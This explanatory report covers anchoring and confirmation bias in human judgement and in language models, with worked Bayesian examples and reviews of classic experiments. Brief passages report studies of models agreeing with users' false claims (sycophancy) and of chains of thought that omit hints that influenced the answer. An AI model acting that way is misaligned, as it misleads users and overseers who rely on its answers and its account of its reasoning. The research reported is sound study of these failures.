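# Anchoring and confirmation bias in AI decision systems, and whether reviewer agents reduce them

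## What anchoring and confirmation bias are, and how to tell them from sound reasoning

Anchoring and confirmation bias are errors in judgement that psychologists documented in people long before anyone used language models. Anchoring occurs when an earlier value or verdict pulls a later judgement towards it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read and weigh evidence in favour of a belief one already holds. People now use language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage, to help make medical, legal and financial decisions, and researchers test the models for the same two errors. One proposed remedy is to add a second model that reviews the first one's decision, often with instructions to look for faults or argue the opposite case.

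To judge whether reviewer agents reduce these biases, we need a way to recognise them. This is hard because earlier values and existing beliefs often carry good information, and a system that ignored them would make worse decisions.

### Anchoring, confirmation bias and sycophancy

The standard description of anchoring comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. It is one of the paper's three heuristics, or rules of thumb. To predict a number, people start from a value they have at hand and adjust it. This usually works well enough, but people tend to adjust too little, even when the starting value comes from a wheel of fortune. In this report, an anchor is any value, label or verdict that precedes a judgement, and anchoring is a shift towards the anchor beyond what its information warrants. A house buyer whose estimate stays near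 the price of the house next door may therefore be reasoning well, while staying near a number from a wheel of fortune is an error.

Confirmation bias covers more kinds of behaviour than anchoring. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defined it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour an existing belief or a hypothesis under test. He distinguished this usually unwitting bias from deliberate advocacy, such as a defence lawyer knowingly collecting only helpful evidence. He also found it in people with nothing at stake, for instance in the number-rule task, where people guess the rule behind three numbers and then mostly test triplets that fit their guess. The definition therefore requires no motive, so researchers can apply it to software.

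Hahn and Harris (2014) pointed out in *What Does It Mean to be Biased* that the term "confirmation bias" now covers both a one-sided search for evidence and a distorted reading of evidence a person already has. They consider distorted reading more harmful, because people who choose where to look still cannot control what they find. A one-sided search is weaker proof of bias than it appears, because looking at cases where a hypothesis predicts a "yes" is often an efficient way to test it.

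Anchoring requires only an earlier value. A nurse who sees a colleague's pain score of 8 before giving her own may drift towards 8, even if she has no theory about the patient and no new evidence to misread. Confirmation bias requires a hypothesis that evidence can support or contradict, and it appears in how the person or system handles that evidence. A diagnosis in a patient's file can produce both effects, because it is an earlier judgement and also a hypothesis that the next doctor may try to confirm.

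A language model is sycophantic when it agrees with what its user appears to believe or want, at the expense of accuracy. Researchers measure sycophancy in very different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, endorsing a user's conduct in a quarrel, supporting a user's politics and failing to question how a user frames a problem. Sycophancy differs from anchoring because it is a response to the user, while an anchor can come from any source.

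To isolate the user's influence, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of the same question, one with no opinion, one with an opinion attributed to an unnamed third party, and one with the opinion attributed to the user. A model may have good reason to change its answer when it learns that somebody holds an opinion, because opinions are evidence. Any extra change that appears only when the opinion is the user's own is sycophancy.

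In more recent models, pleasing the user seems to be a smaller part of sycophancy than the name suggests. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, put false claims into multiple-choice questions that four models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, had answered correctly. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently credible outside source. Telling them that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference. An earlier verdict can evidently mislead a model even when there is no user to please.

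### Where an earlier verdict enters a decision system

The prompt is the text that gives a model its task. The context is everything the model receives when it produces an answer, including the prompt, earlier messages, documents, and results from other programs. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text that comes before the answer. The chain of thought is an unreliable record of what influenced the answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models were influenced by hints but mentioned those hints less than half the time.

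An agent is a large language model (LLM) that acts over several steps, often with tools such as search. An LLM judge is a model that scores or classifies outputs, for instance by picking the better of two essays. A reviewer agent is a model call that examines another model's decision before it takes effect.

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to sort patients with severe headache. The word "migraine" can enter the agent's context in several ways. A doctor may type that she suspects migraine, or the same model may have written "probable migraine" in a summary at an earlier step. Stored records may contain the word, sometimes in several places because staff copied an old entry forward. Search results may also include it, especially if the agent searched for "migraine with stiff neck". A reviewer agent can also get it from the verdict it is reviewing.

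How a claim reaches a model seems to matter less than how well supported the claim looks. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, false claims were among the most influential when they came directly from a lookup tool, but most models changed their answers nearly as much when a user reported that the tool had returned the claim.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a person who tells a chatbot her hypothesis and receives examples that the chatbot selected to fit it. If she treats those examples as independent evidence, her updating is circular, even if every step of her own reasoning is correct. The same would hold for an agent that treats search results as independent evidence when its search terms already contain the diagnosis it is supposed to check.

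### How much weight an earlier verdict deserves

An invented case shows how to use an earlier verdict soundly. A patient arrives with a referral note on which a doctor has written "migraine". Notes with that diagnosis are right 80% of the time, and the only other possibility is a haemorrhage (a bleed in the brain), so the odds of migraine against haemorrhage are 4:1. An examination then produces a finding that the referring doctor didn't have, and that is five times more likely in patients with a haemorrhage than in patients with migraine.

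Bayes' rule gives the new odds. One multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, the probability of the finding under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other:

4/1 × 1/5 = 4/5

Odds of 4:5 mean four chances of migraine for every five of haemorrhage, so the probability of migraine is 4/9, or about 44%. The note was informative, and migraine was the more likely diagnosis before the finding, but the finding is strong enough to make haemorrhage more likely.

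A system that stays at 75% has given the finding too little weight. It has moved the odds of migraine only from 4:1 to 3:1, which would be right if the finding were one and a third times as likely under haemorrhage as under migraine, but it is five times as likely. A system that ignores the note altogether also errs, because it discards a source that is right four times in five. If the two conditions are equally common among referred patients, that system starts from even odds and ends at 1:5, a 17% probability of migraine.

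The system could also arrive at roughly 75% if a clerk had copied the note's diagnosis into a stored summary and the system counted the note and the summary as independent reports. Starting from the same even odds, it would multiply them by four twice.

| Treatment of the information | Odds, migraine to haemorrhage | Probability of migraine |
|---|---|---|
| Note and finding each counted once | 4:5 | 44% |
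| Finding ignored | 4:1 | 80% |
| Note ignored | 1:5 | 17% |
| Note counted twice | 16:5 | 76% |

Hahn and Harris defend Bayes' rule as the standard for such cases because other ways of updating need more evidence, on average, to come equally close to the truth. Atwell and colleagues apply the rule to language models. They ask a model for its initial probability and for the probability of the evidence under each outcome, calculate the updated probability that follows from these, and compare it with the one the model states. This tests whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model can pass even if all of them are wrong. Real cases also usually lack the inputs that Bayes' rule needs (few referral notes come with a known error rate, for example), so the rule gives the direction of a sound update more often than its exact size.

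Some of Claude Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy is reluctance to change an answer at all, which resembles ignoring the note. Shapira and colleagues found that when a user suggested an answer that conflicted with the model's own, Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. On those rates alone, Opus 5 looks much sounder. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%, and in half of those questions the model had started out wrong and the suggestion was correct.

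### Why one answer cannot show bias

Of every hundred patients with this note and this finding, about 44 do have migraine. For those 44, the system that stayed at 75% will look better than the one that calculated correctly. The outcome of a single case is therefore a poor guide to whether a system reasoned well, so Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time rather than by whether the answer proved right.

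Even when the correct probability is known, one wrong answer is not enough to identify the cause of the error. The 75% figure could result from attachment to the note, a duplicated record, or what psychologists call conservatism, a general tendency to update too little. Hahn and Harris describe experiments from the 1960s in which people drew coloured chips from a bag of uncertain composition and revised their beliefs in the right direction, but by less than Bayes' rule requires. A system with this tendency would underreact to the finding whatever diagnosis the note contained. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, which makes the cause harder to identify.

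A matched comparison solves most of this problem. The experimenter runs the same case many times in two versions that are identical except for the anchor or the planted hypothesis. The difference in outcome between the two is the bias effect. Suppose the agent reads a patient file in which a clerk has entered a random diagnosis and noted that it is random. If the agent gives migraine an average probability of 60% when the entry is "migraine" and 45% when it is "haemorrhage", the bias effect is 15 percentage points. The experimenter can measure this without knowing any patient's true diagnosis.

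Current studies follow this logic. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the model every test item twice, with and without the trigger, and do not infer bias from either answer alone. Kraishan runs each version ten times, averages the choices on a fixed scale, and divides the difference between the two averages by the length of the scale. On an eleven-point scale, which has a length of 10, a move from an average of 5 to 7 gives a score of 0.2. The score is positive if people typically move in the same direction.

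The method's weak point is its assumption that the feature the experimenter changed is irrelevant. If the informative note had read "haemorrhage", with the same 80% reliability, the finding would have taken the odds of migraine from 1:4 to 1:20, a probability of about 5%. A sound system's estimates for the two versions should therefore differ by about 40 percentage points. Only a larger gap would count as anchoring on the note, and a gap of 10 points would mean that the system had made too little use of it.

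Researchers have mistaken sound reasoning for bias before. Hahn and Harris report simulations in which rational agents filled in the standard questionnaires for unrealistic optimism and were scored as optimists because of how the questionnaires were built. Similarly, *The skeptical import of motivated reasoning* (2023) argues that people who examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence need not be irrational. A doctor with strong grounds for a diagnosis does well to repeat a laboratory test that contradicts it, since a faulty test may be the more likely explanation. Researchers can avoid the problem by using random or irrelevant anchors, but if they use realistic verdicts, they have to specify how much influence each verdict deserved.

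### What "bias" claims about a model

When applied to a language model, "bias" describes a pattern in behaviour and does not imply the same cause as in people. Atwell and colleagues use "beliefs" to mean only the probabilities a model writes when prompted for them. Kraishan calls an answer biased if it depends on a feature of the prompt that should not matter.

Some evidence supports this caution. Kraishan tested seven models, all released before 2026, on six biases with five scenarios each. Only anchoring ran in the same direction as in humans. On the confirmation-bias scenarios, all seven models leaned the opposite way, though with five scenarios the reversal was not statistically reliable. If models had simply absorbed human habits of thought from human writing, we would expect the two effects to appear together. Huang and colleagues add that researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone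 whether a bias comes from a stable feature of the model's computation or from sensitivity to the wording of a prompt, and the two call for different remedies.

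## Anchoring in human judgement

In the best-known experiment on anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. *Judgment under Uncertainty* reports median estimates of 25% for the group whose number was 10 and 45% for the group whose number was 65. Participants could see that the number came from a wheel, so the whole gap of 20 percentage points counts as anchoring. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

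People can also produce an anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The students had time for a few multiplications and a guess at the rest, and the first few steps give a larger result when the sequence starts with 8. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups stayed far too close to their partial results.

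Tversky and Kahneman thought that anchoring also explains some overconfidence. Someone giving a range for an uncertain quantity, such as the value of a stock index, will probably start from a best guess and move outwards too little. In most of the studies they reviewed, the true value fell outside the range about 30% of the time, when it should have done so only 2% of the time.

They tested the idea with 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, one group gave a low and a high value that they thought the truth had a one-in-ten chance of lying beyond, or odds of 9:1 against. A second group saw the first group's median answers and estimated those odds. Without bias, they should also have said 9:1, but their median odds were 3:1. The first group had probably started from a best guess, and the second from even odds or the value they were shown.

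### The anchoring index

Twenty percentage points on one question are hard to compare with 500 miles on another. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) therefore developed a standard procedure. A calibration group first estimates each quantity without an anchor. The researchers then take the values at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates and use them as the low and high anchors for new participants. The anchoring index is the gap between the two groups' median estimates as a share of the gap between the anchors:

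anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune this gives

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55 ≈ 0.36

The index is 0 if both groups have the same median estimate, and 1 if the medians are as far apart as the anchors, which would happen if everyone repeated the number they had seen. The index of 0.36 means the medians were a little over a third as far apart as the anchors.

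The index depends partly on the experimenter's choice of anchors. If the wheel had shown 10 and 95 and the medians had still been 25 and 45, the index would have dropped to 20/85, about 0.24, even though the answers were as far apart as before. Setting the anchors at fixed percentiles makes different questions easier to compare, but it doesn't help with informative anchors, where a high index may reflect a sound response.

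The index also describes groups better than individuals. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that existing measures of an individual's susceptibility are unreliable.

### Four explanations

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by proposing that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. For a while, psychologists doubted that people adjusted at all. Epley and Gilovich revived the explanation in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), but only for anchors that people generate themselves. For instance, when asked for the freezing point of vodka, many people think of 0°C, the freezing point of water, know that it is too high, and adjust downwards.

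Epley and Gilovich had some participants nod and others shake their heads while they answered, on the theory that nodding makes people readier to accept a value. Those who nodded stayed closer to the anchor, but only when they had come up with the anchor themselves. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), Epley and Gilovich argued that people adjust from an anchor and stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who believes vodka freezes somewhere between −10°C and −30°C, for example, would adjust down from an anchor of 0°C and stop at −10°C, the edge of the range nearest the anchor.

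This explanation doesn't easily account for plausible anchors. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), pointed to a study by Northcraft and Neale in which people valued a house after seeing one of four listing prices between $65,900 and $83,900. The actual listing price was $74,900. All four prices were believable, so nobody had an obvious reason to adjust, yet the valuations followed the prices.

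Strack and Mussweiler instead proposed that anchoring results from selective accessibility. A person asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles may imagine the river running the full height of the United States, while someone asked about 200 miles need only think about Louisiana. Both consider whether the river might have the suggested length, which brings to mind facts that fit it, and those facts are still fresh when they give their own estimates. They are using a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis by examining cases in which it predicts the property of interest. Their use of this strategy makes anchoring closely related to confirmation bias.

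If an anchor works by bringing facts to mind, it should have less effect when those facts don't bear on the second question. Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students whether a landmark was larger or smaller than a given figure, for example whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres (25 metres for the low-anchor group). Some students then estimated the same dimension and others a different one, such as the gate's width. Measured in standard deviations from the average for each question, the high-anchor and low-anchor groups' answers were 1.75 apart on the same dimension but only 0.24 apart on a different one, although the anchors were the same numbers. Simply having a number in mind therefore cannot explain most of the effect.

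The study split 32 students across four conditions, with eight in each, and the selective accessibility theory has since done badly in larger tests. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) repeated what they considered the theory's signature test in four experiments and tried a different method in a fifth. None of the five supported the theory. The researchers also doubted the reasoning behind the signature test, so the failures count against the test as well as the theory.

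Frederick and Mochon propose a third explanation, that the anchor changes how people use the response scale but not their idea of the object. Someone who has just thought about 150 metres may picture the same gate as before but feel that "40 metres" is too small for it. In Frederick and Mochon's experiments, exposure to a number changed how people used that scale but did not carry over to related judgements on other scales. If this explanation is right, some anchored answers express a sound judgement with the wrong number. An experiment by Mussweiler is hard to reconcile with this view, because the anchor still influenced estimates a week later, when its effect on the use of a scale should have worn off.

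Lieder and colleagues ask how an ideal thinker would adjust an estimate away from an anchor if time spent thinking carried a penalty. Each further adjustment improves the estimate a little, until the improvement is no longer worth the delay. It is then reasonable to stop, even though the estimate is still biased towards the anchor. In their experiments, people did lean more on the anchor when the penalty for taking time was higher. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, object that the task differed so much from the usual ones that it is hard to say whether the result was anchoring at all.

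Röseler and colleagues tested whether time pressure strengthens anchoring. If people move away from an anchor step by step, hurrying them should leave them closer to it. The team ran four studies with 898 participants in total, and preregistered each one by publicly fixing its hypotheses and analysis beforehand. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a figure about half or twice the real one. A two-minute limit made people about twice as fast (a median of 124 seconds against 266) but did not make anchoring significantly stronger. The other three studies also found no effect of time.

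One weakness of the first study is that the people with a time limit did not report feeling more hurried than the others. Estimates were on average 1,567 km longer after high anchors than after low ones, but some of this gap reflects good reasoning, because the hints were true and "shorter than 4,000 km" should lead a sensible person to a different estimate than "longer than 1,000 km".

Researchers have not settled on any one of the four explanations. Simmons (2010) found that people adjust from anchors supplied by others as well as from their own, so Epley and Gilovich's division between the two has not lasted. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, argue from eye movements during estimation that both processes occur. Harris and Speekenbrink (2023), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, also think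 several processes probably produce anchoring, possibly at the same time.

How to reduce the effect depends on which explanation is right. If people stop adjusting too early, more time or better pay should help. If the anchor brings to mind mostly facts that support it, people need facts against it, which is the reason for asking them to consider the opposite. If the anchor distorts the scale, neither remedy would do much, and changing how people give their answers would make more sense.

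### Estate agents and judges

Anchoring also affects experienced professionals. In Northcraft and Neale's house-price study, professional estate agents' valuations followed the listing price too. Margin Notes, a set of anonymous online notes on Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, gives the agents' anchoring index as about 40%. At that rate, raising the listing price from $65,900 to $83,900 would add about $7,200 to an agent's valuation. The 40% figure is second-hand, so it is only a rough guide.

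The agents insisted that the listing price had not affected their valuations, so their own accounts did not reveal what had influenced them. It is less clear whether they were wrong to be influenced, because a seller who knows about a leaking roof or a new kitchen will price the house accordingly.

The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* describes a rape case with mixed evidence in which the prosecutor demands 34 months in prison. Trial judges, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, gave sentences that followed the demand. A judge might defend following the demand because prosecutors know their cases and don't choose their demands arbitrarily.

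That defence does not apply when the number is irrelevant to the case. Röseler and colleagues cite Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), who studied irrelevant anchors, as evidence that random or uninformative starting points can bias judges' decisions. A meta-analysis of legal experiments, which Palo Alto University summarises, also finds anchoring in legal decisions, though the strength of the effect seems to depend on the situation.

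### What survived repetition

The largest review so far, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* by Schley and Weingarten, collected 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one, and found an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, this means the typical person in a high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than about 80% of the people in a low-anchor group. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to leave unsuccessful experiments unpublished, but the effect stayed large after they corrected for it.

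Results varied widely around the average. Schley and Weingarten attribute about 94% of this variation to real differences between the experiments and the rest to chance. Some kinds of anchor, including random numbers, produced much smaller effects or none, although the field's most famous experiment took its anchors from a wheel of fortune. This suggests that the average of 0.825 overstates the bias, because the anchors with larger effects were often numbers that people had some reason to take seriously.

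Incidental anchors, which are numbers that people see but are not asked to use, have not reliably influenced estimates. In the standard experiment, by contrast, participants have to compare the anchor with the quantity they are about to estimate. In an early study by Wilson and colleagues, people who had copied out five pages of numbers gave estimates that leaned towards those numbers, but Schley and Weingarten now list incidental anchors among the types with reduced or null effects. Röseler and colleagues report similarly weak evidence for numbers shown too briefly for people to notice. An earlier study had found that such numbers influenced price estimates under time pressure, but a later attempt to replicate it failed.

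Standard anchors have produced anchoring much more reliably. In the last of their four studies on time, Röseler and colleagues used the classic estimation questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman and again found anchoring. When they changed the form of the answer, the results were mixed for people who marked a visual scale, and the effect disappeared for quick choices between two options. This fits the idea that anchoring depends partly on how people express a judgement, although the studies were not designed to test that.

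An influential experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec suggested that a random number could change how much people would pay for ordinary goods. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes a later attempt to replicate this by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, who found very weak anchoring for such goods and none for lotteries. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people will pay or accept, finds a moderate effect, smaller than early studies reported.

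### When anchoring weakens

Strack and Mussweiler reason that if a person knows the Mississippi is 2,350 miles long, a question about 3,000 miles should not affect her estimate. Partial knowledge should reduce anchoring by narrowing the range of values that seem possible. Lee (2021) describes this in terms of noise: the vaguer a person's mental picture of the quantity, the larger the anchoring effect. Schley and Weingarten's preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, includes a new preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, in which the effect also varied with knowledge.

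Familiarity with a subject doesn't always prevent anchoring, however. The experiments in *What have I just done?* found that anchors shifted people's judgements of their own recent behaviour, which they ought to know better than anyone else. Estate agents know a lot about houses in general, but they may still be unsure what a particular house is worth, and that uncertainty allows an anchor to influence their estimate.

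An anchor had less influence when it came from a different dimension than the question, both in the preregistered experiment and in the study of the Brandenburg Gate. Moderate anchors also tend to influence estimates more than extreme ones, though even an absurd anchor can have some effect. In other experiments, people's estimates shifted after they considered whether Gandhi lived to be 140. Because the most influential anchors tend to look reasonable, they are hard to notice and discount.

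The evidence on incentives is contradictory. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Schley and Weingarten found smaller anchoring effects in published studies that offered incentives, but their own large experiment found no such difference. Simmons suggests that people who try harder adjust further from the anchor, but often don't know whether the right answer lies above or below it, so their adjustments cancel out on average. On this view, payment should help when people know which way to adjust, as they do when estimating vodka's freezing point from 0°C.

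Warning people about anchoring has not reliably reduced it. In a 2005 study by Epley and Gilovich with 48 participants, people who had heard about anchoring beforehand moved further from their own anchors. Norris (2019) repeated the study three times, with 207, 195 and 197 participants, and found no consistent benefit. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022), in *Replicating Epley and Gilovich*, ran three further replications with 653 people. Anchoring appeared reliably, and its strength did not change with a warning, a distracting second task, or how much people enjoyed hard thinking.

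## Confirmation bias in human judgement

People can favour a hypothesis when they choose what to test or read, when they interpret what they find, and when they decide how much the findings should change their minds. A doctor who suspects migraine might order only tests whose results she expects to fit migraine. She might read an unclear scan as normal, or accept that it looks abnormal but barely doubt her diagnosis. The evidence for bias differs considerably across these three steps, so showing bias in one doesn't establish it in the others.

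### Choosing what to test

The number-rule task comes from *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule he had in mind. To discover it, the students wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and after every set Wason told them whether it followed the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

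One 19-year-old student began like this:

| Numbers she tried | Her reason | Fit "even numbers rising by two"? | Follow Wason's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Two added each time | Yes | Yes |
| 14, 16, 18 | Even numbers in order of magnitude | Yes | Yes |
| 20, 22, 24 | Same reason | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 3, 5 | Two added to the preceding number | No | Yes |

The guess "even numbers rising by two" fits the first three tests. It would fit any similar test too, because every set of even numbers rising by two also follows the actual rule, which is any rising numbers. Only 1, 3, 5 refutes the guess, since those numbers are odd and still follow the rule. The student then announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time. This fitted all her sets but was still wrong. She announced three more wrong rules, all about equal steps between the numbers, before she tried 1,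 4, 9 and found the right one after 17 minutes.

In Wason's experiment, a student who guesses that the rule is "rising by two" needs a "yes" for a set that her guess excludes, such as 2, 6, 10, to find out that it is too narrow. A "no" would not help her much. The set 6, 4, 2 gets a "no", but she would expect that if her guess were right.

Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule at their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced any. The six tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, and the 22 tried fewer than four. The six also tried an average of 1.79 sets that conflicted with their own earlier ideas for every set that fit them, compared with 0.24 for the 22. Thirteen of the 22 announced only one wrong rule, and ten of those thirteen gave the correct rule next. The other nine announced two or more wrong rules.

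Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs. According to Nickerson, Wetherick objected in 1962 that nobody can tell from a set of numbers why a student chose it. A student who tries 3, 5, 7 may be collecting another example of "rising by two" or trying to rule out "even numbers". The 19-year-old's 1, 3, 5 did rule out "even numbers", but judging by her stated reason, she meant it as another example of adding two.

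### When a positive test strategy works

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, raised a more basic objection. Wason's students mostly used a positive test strategy, which means they tried sets that would follow the rule if their guess was right. Wason described this as seeking confirmation, but a positive test can also refute a guess. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student testing "rising by two" with 1, 3, 5 would have heard "no" and known that her guess was wrong.

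A negative test examines a case in which the guess predicts a "no". Which kind of test can expose a wrong guess depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. For the guess "rising by two", the possibilities are:

| True rule | Relation of the guess to the rule | Can a positive test refute the guess? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising numbers | Too narrow | No | Yes, with 2, 4, 7 |
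| Three even numbers | Partly overlapping | Yes, with 1, 3, 5 | Yes, with 4, 6, 2 |
| Consecutive even numbers, rising | Too broad | Yes, with 1, 3, 5 | No |
| Falling numbers | No overlap | Yes, with any set | Yes, with 7, 5, 1 |
| Rising by two | Identical | No | No |

Wason's opening example of 2, 4, 6 rules out "falling numbers". He deliberately chose a rule broader than the obvious guesses. Outside the laboratory, people rarely know how their guess relates to the truth. Klayman and Ha therefore asked which kind of test is more likely to refute a wrong guess when the investigator knows only roughly how common the property being investigated is.

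Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's hypothesis about who has it picks out 100 people, 60 of them correctly. In a positive test, the doctor examines someone the hypothesis picks out. Forty of those 100 people are healthy, so the test has a 40% chance of showing that the hypothesis is wrong. In a negative test, the doctor examines one of the other 900 people. Forty of them are ill, so the chance of showing that the hypothesis is wrong is about 4.4%.

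More generally, if a share *p* of all cases has the property and the hypothesis picks out the same share, then

chance that a positive test refutes = (1 − *p*)/*p* × chance that a negative test refutes

With *p* at 10%, positive tests are nine times as likely as negative tests to refute the hypothesis. They are more likely to refute it whenever the property occurs in fewer than half of all cases, and Klayman and Ha argue that most things people investigate are rarer than that. Schizophrenia, for example, affects less than 1% of the population. The rule in Wason's task is also fairly rare, since only about one in six random sets of three numbers is in rising order. But the advantage of positive tests depends on the hypothesis covering about as many cases as the rule, and it disappears in this task because "rising by two" covers far fewer.

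Which test is better also depends on which mistake would do more harm. An employer who most wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should check on the applicants she judged competent, which is a positive test. A health service that most wants to avoid missing carriers of an infectious disease should instead re-examine people it has cleared, which is a negative test.

Tweney and colleagues made the number task much easier by changing only the labels. Instead of answering "yes" or "no", the experimenter called rising sets "DAX" and all other sets "MED". According to Klayman and Ha, people then succeeded much more often while using even fewer negative tests, because they treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for examples of each. A low count of negative tests is therefore a poor measure of how well someone is reasoning, which matters for researchers who now give the task to language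 models.

### Choosing what to read

People choosing articles to read are less likely to run into unwelcome evidence than people testing a number rule, because an article's title usually shows which side it takes. In *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) reviewed experiments on this kind of choice, which psychologists call selective exposure. They left out studies of positive testing because, as Klayman and Ha had pointed out, a positive test can still produce evidence against the belief being tested. For example, someone who suspects that a stranger is an extravert and asks whether he enjoys parties may still hear "no".

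In a typical experiment, participants state an opinion or make a decision, such as whether a defendant is guilty. They then choose from a list of articles, half supporting their view and half opposing it. Hart and colleagues combined 91 studies, with just under 8,000 participants in total, and found an average preference for supporting information of 0.36 standard deviations. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* translates this into a ratio of 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one. At that ratio, someone choosing between one supporting and one opposing article would pick the supporting one about 66% of the time.

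The preference was stronger among people who were closed-minded or strongly committed to their view, and weaker among people who were confident in it. It reversed when opposing information helped with a task at hand. For example, people who expected to take part in a debate chose more opposing articles because they needed to know which arguments to rebut.

Some of the preference may be sensible, since people with good grounds for an opinion can expect articles that support it to be more accurate. But Hart and colleagues found a weaker preference when the available information was of low quality. Readers who wanted only accuracy should have been more willing to read the other side when the articles were excellent. The pattern fits better with people protecting their opinions from strong challenges.

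People's surroundings may limit what they read more than their own choices do. Freedman and Sears concluded in 1965 that people mostly encounter agreeable information because most of the information around them is agreeable. The laboratory experiments available then contradicted a preference for agreeable information about as often as they supported one. Hart and colleagues later combined many more studies and found a preference on average, though it varied with the situation.

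### Interpreting what one finds

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment on how people interpret evidence. The experimenters chose 48 Stanford students with firm views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One compared neighbouring states and the other followed murder rates over time. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so a general preference for one method could not explain the outcome.

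Students first saw only the results of a study, and then its methods, criticisms of it and the researchers' replies. They rated how well the researchers had conducted it on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reproduce the average ratings:

| Study | Supporters of capital punishment | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Found that the death penalty deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 |
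| Found that it does not | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Each side thought the study it agreed with was better, an effect Lord and colleagues called biased assimilation. Later studies have replicated this effect. When Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online, supporters rated the study that supported their view 3.2 points above the other, and opponents did the same by 2.8 points. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial biased assimilation on two controversial issues.

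People seem to judge arguments they disagree with as weaker because they scrutinize them more. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which participants spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, looked for more ways to refute them, and judged them weaker. A reader who does this may find real faults in an opposing argument but miss equally serious faults in a supporting one.

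A more basic error is to ask only how well the evidence fits one's own hypothesis. If 90% of people with a certain disease have a fever, a doctor may take a patient's fever as strong support for that diagnosis. But if 90% of people with a rival disease also have a fever, the fever doesn't help the doctor choose between them. Nickerson cites several studies in which people considered the first percentage and neglected the second. He also reports Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom's argument that this neglect explains much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias.

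Perkins, Farady and Bushey found that people tended to think of reasons for their own side of an issue but could also produce reasons for the other side when asked. Their one-sidedness therefore came more from not looking for opposing reasons than from being unable to find them. Some of it may even reflect what people consider good reasoning, since Baron found that many rated one-sided arguments above two-sided ones.

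### Weighing the evidence

Because a study can change people's minds even if they think poorly of it, Lord and colleagues also asked students how their attitudes had changed. After reading both studies, supporters of capital punishment reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it. The mixed evidence had apparently driven the two sides further apart, which is called attitude polarization.

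When the students knew only the results, both sides reported becoming more favourable to capital punishment after the study that supported it and less favourable after the study that did not. Their views diverged only after they read the details and criticisms, which may have given each side grounds for dismissing the study it disliked.

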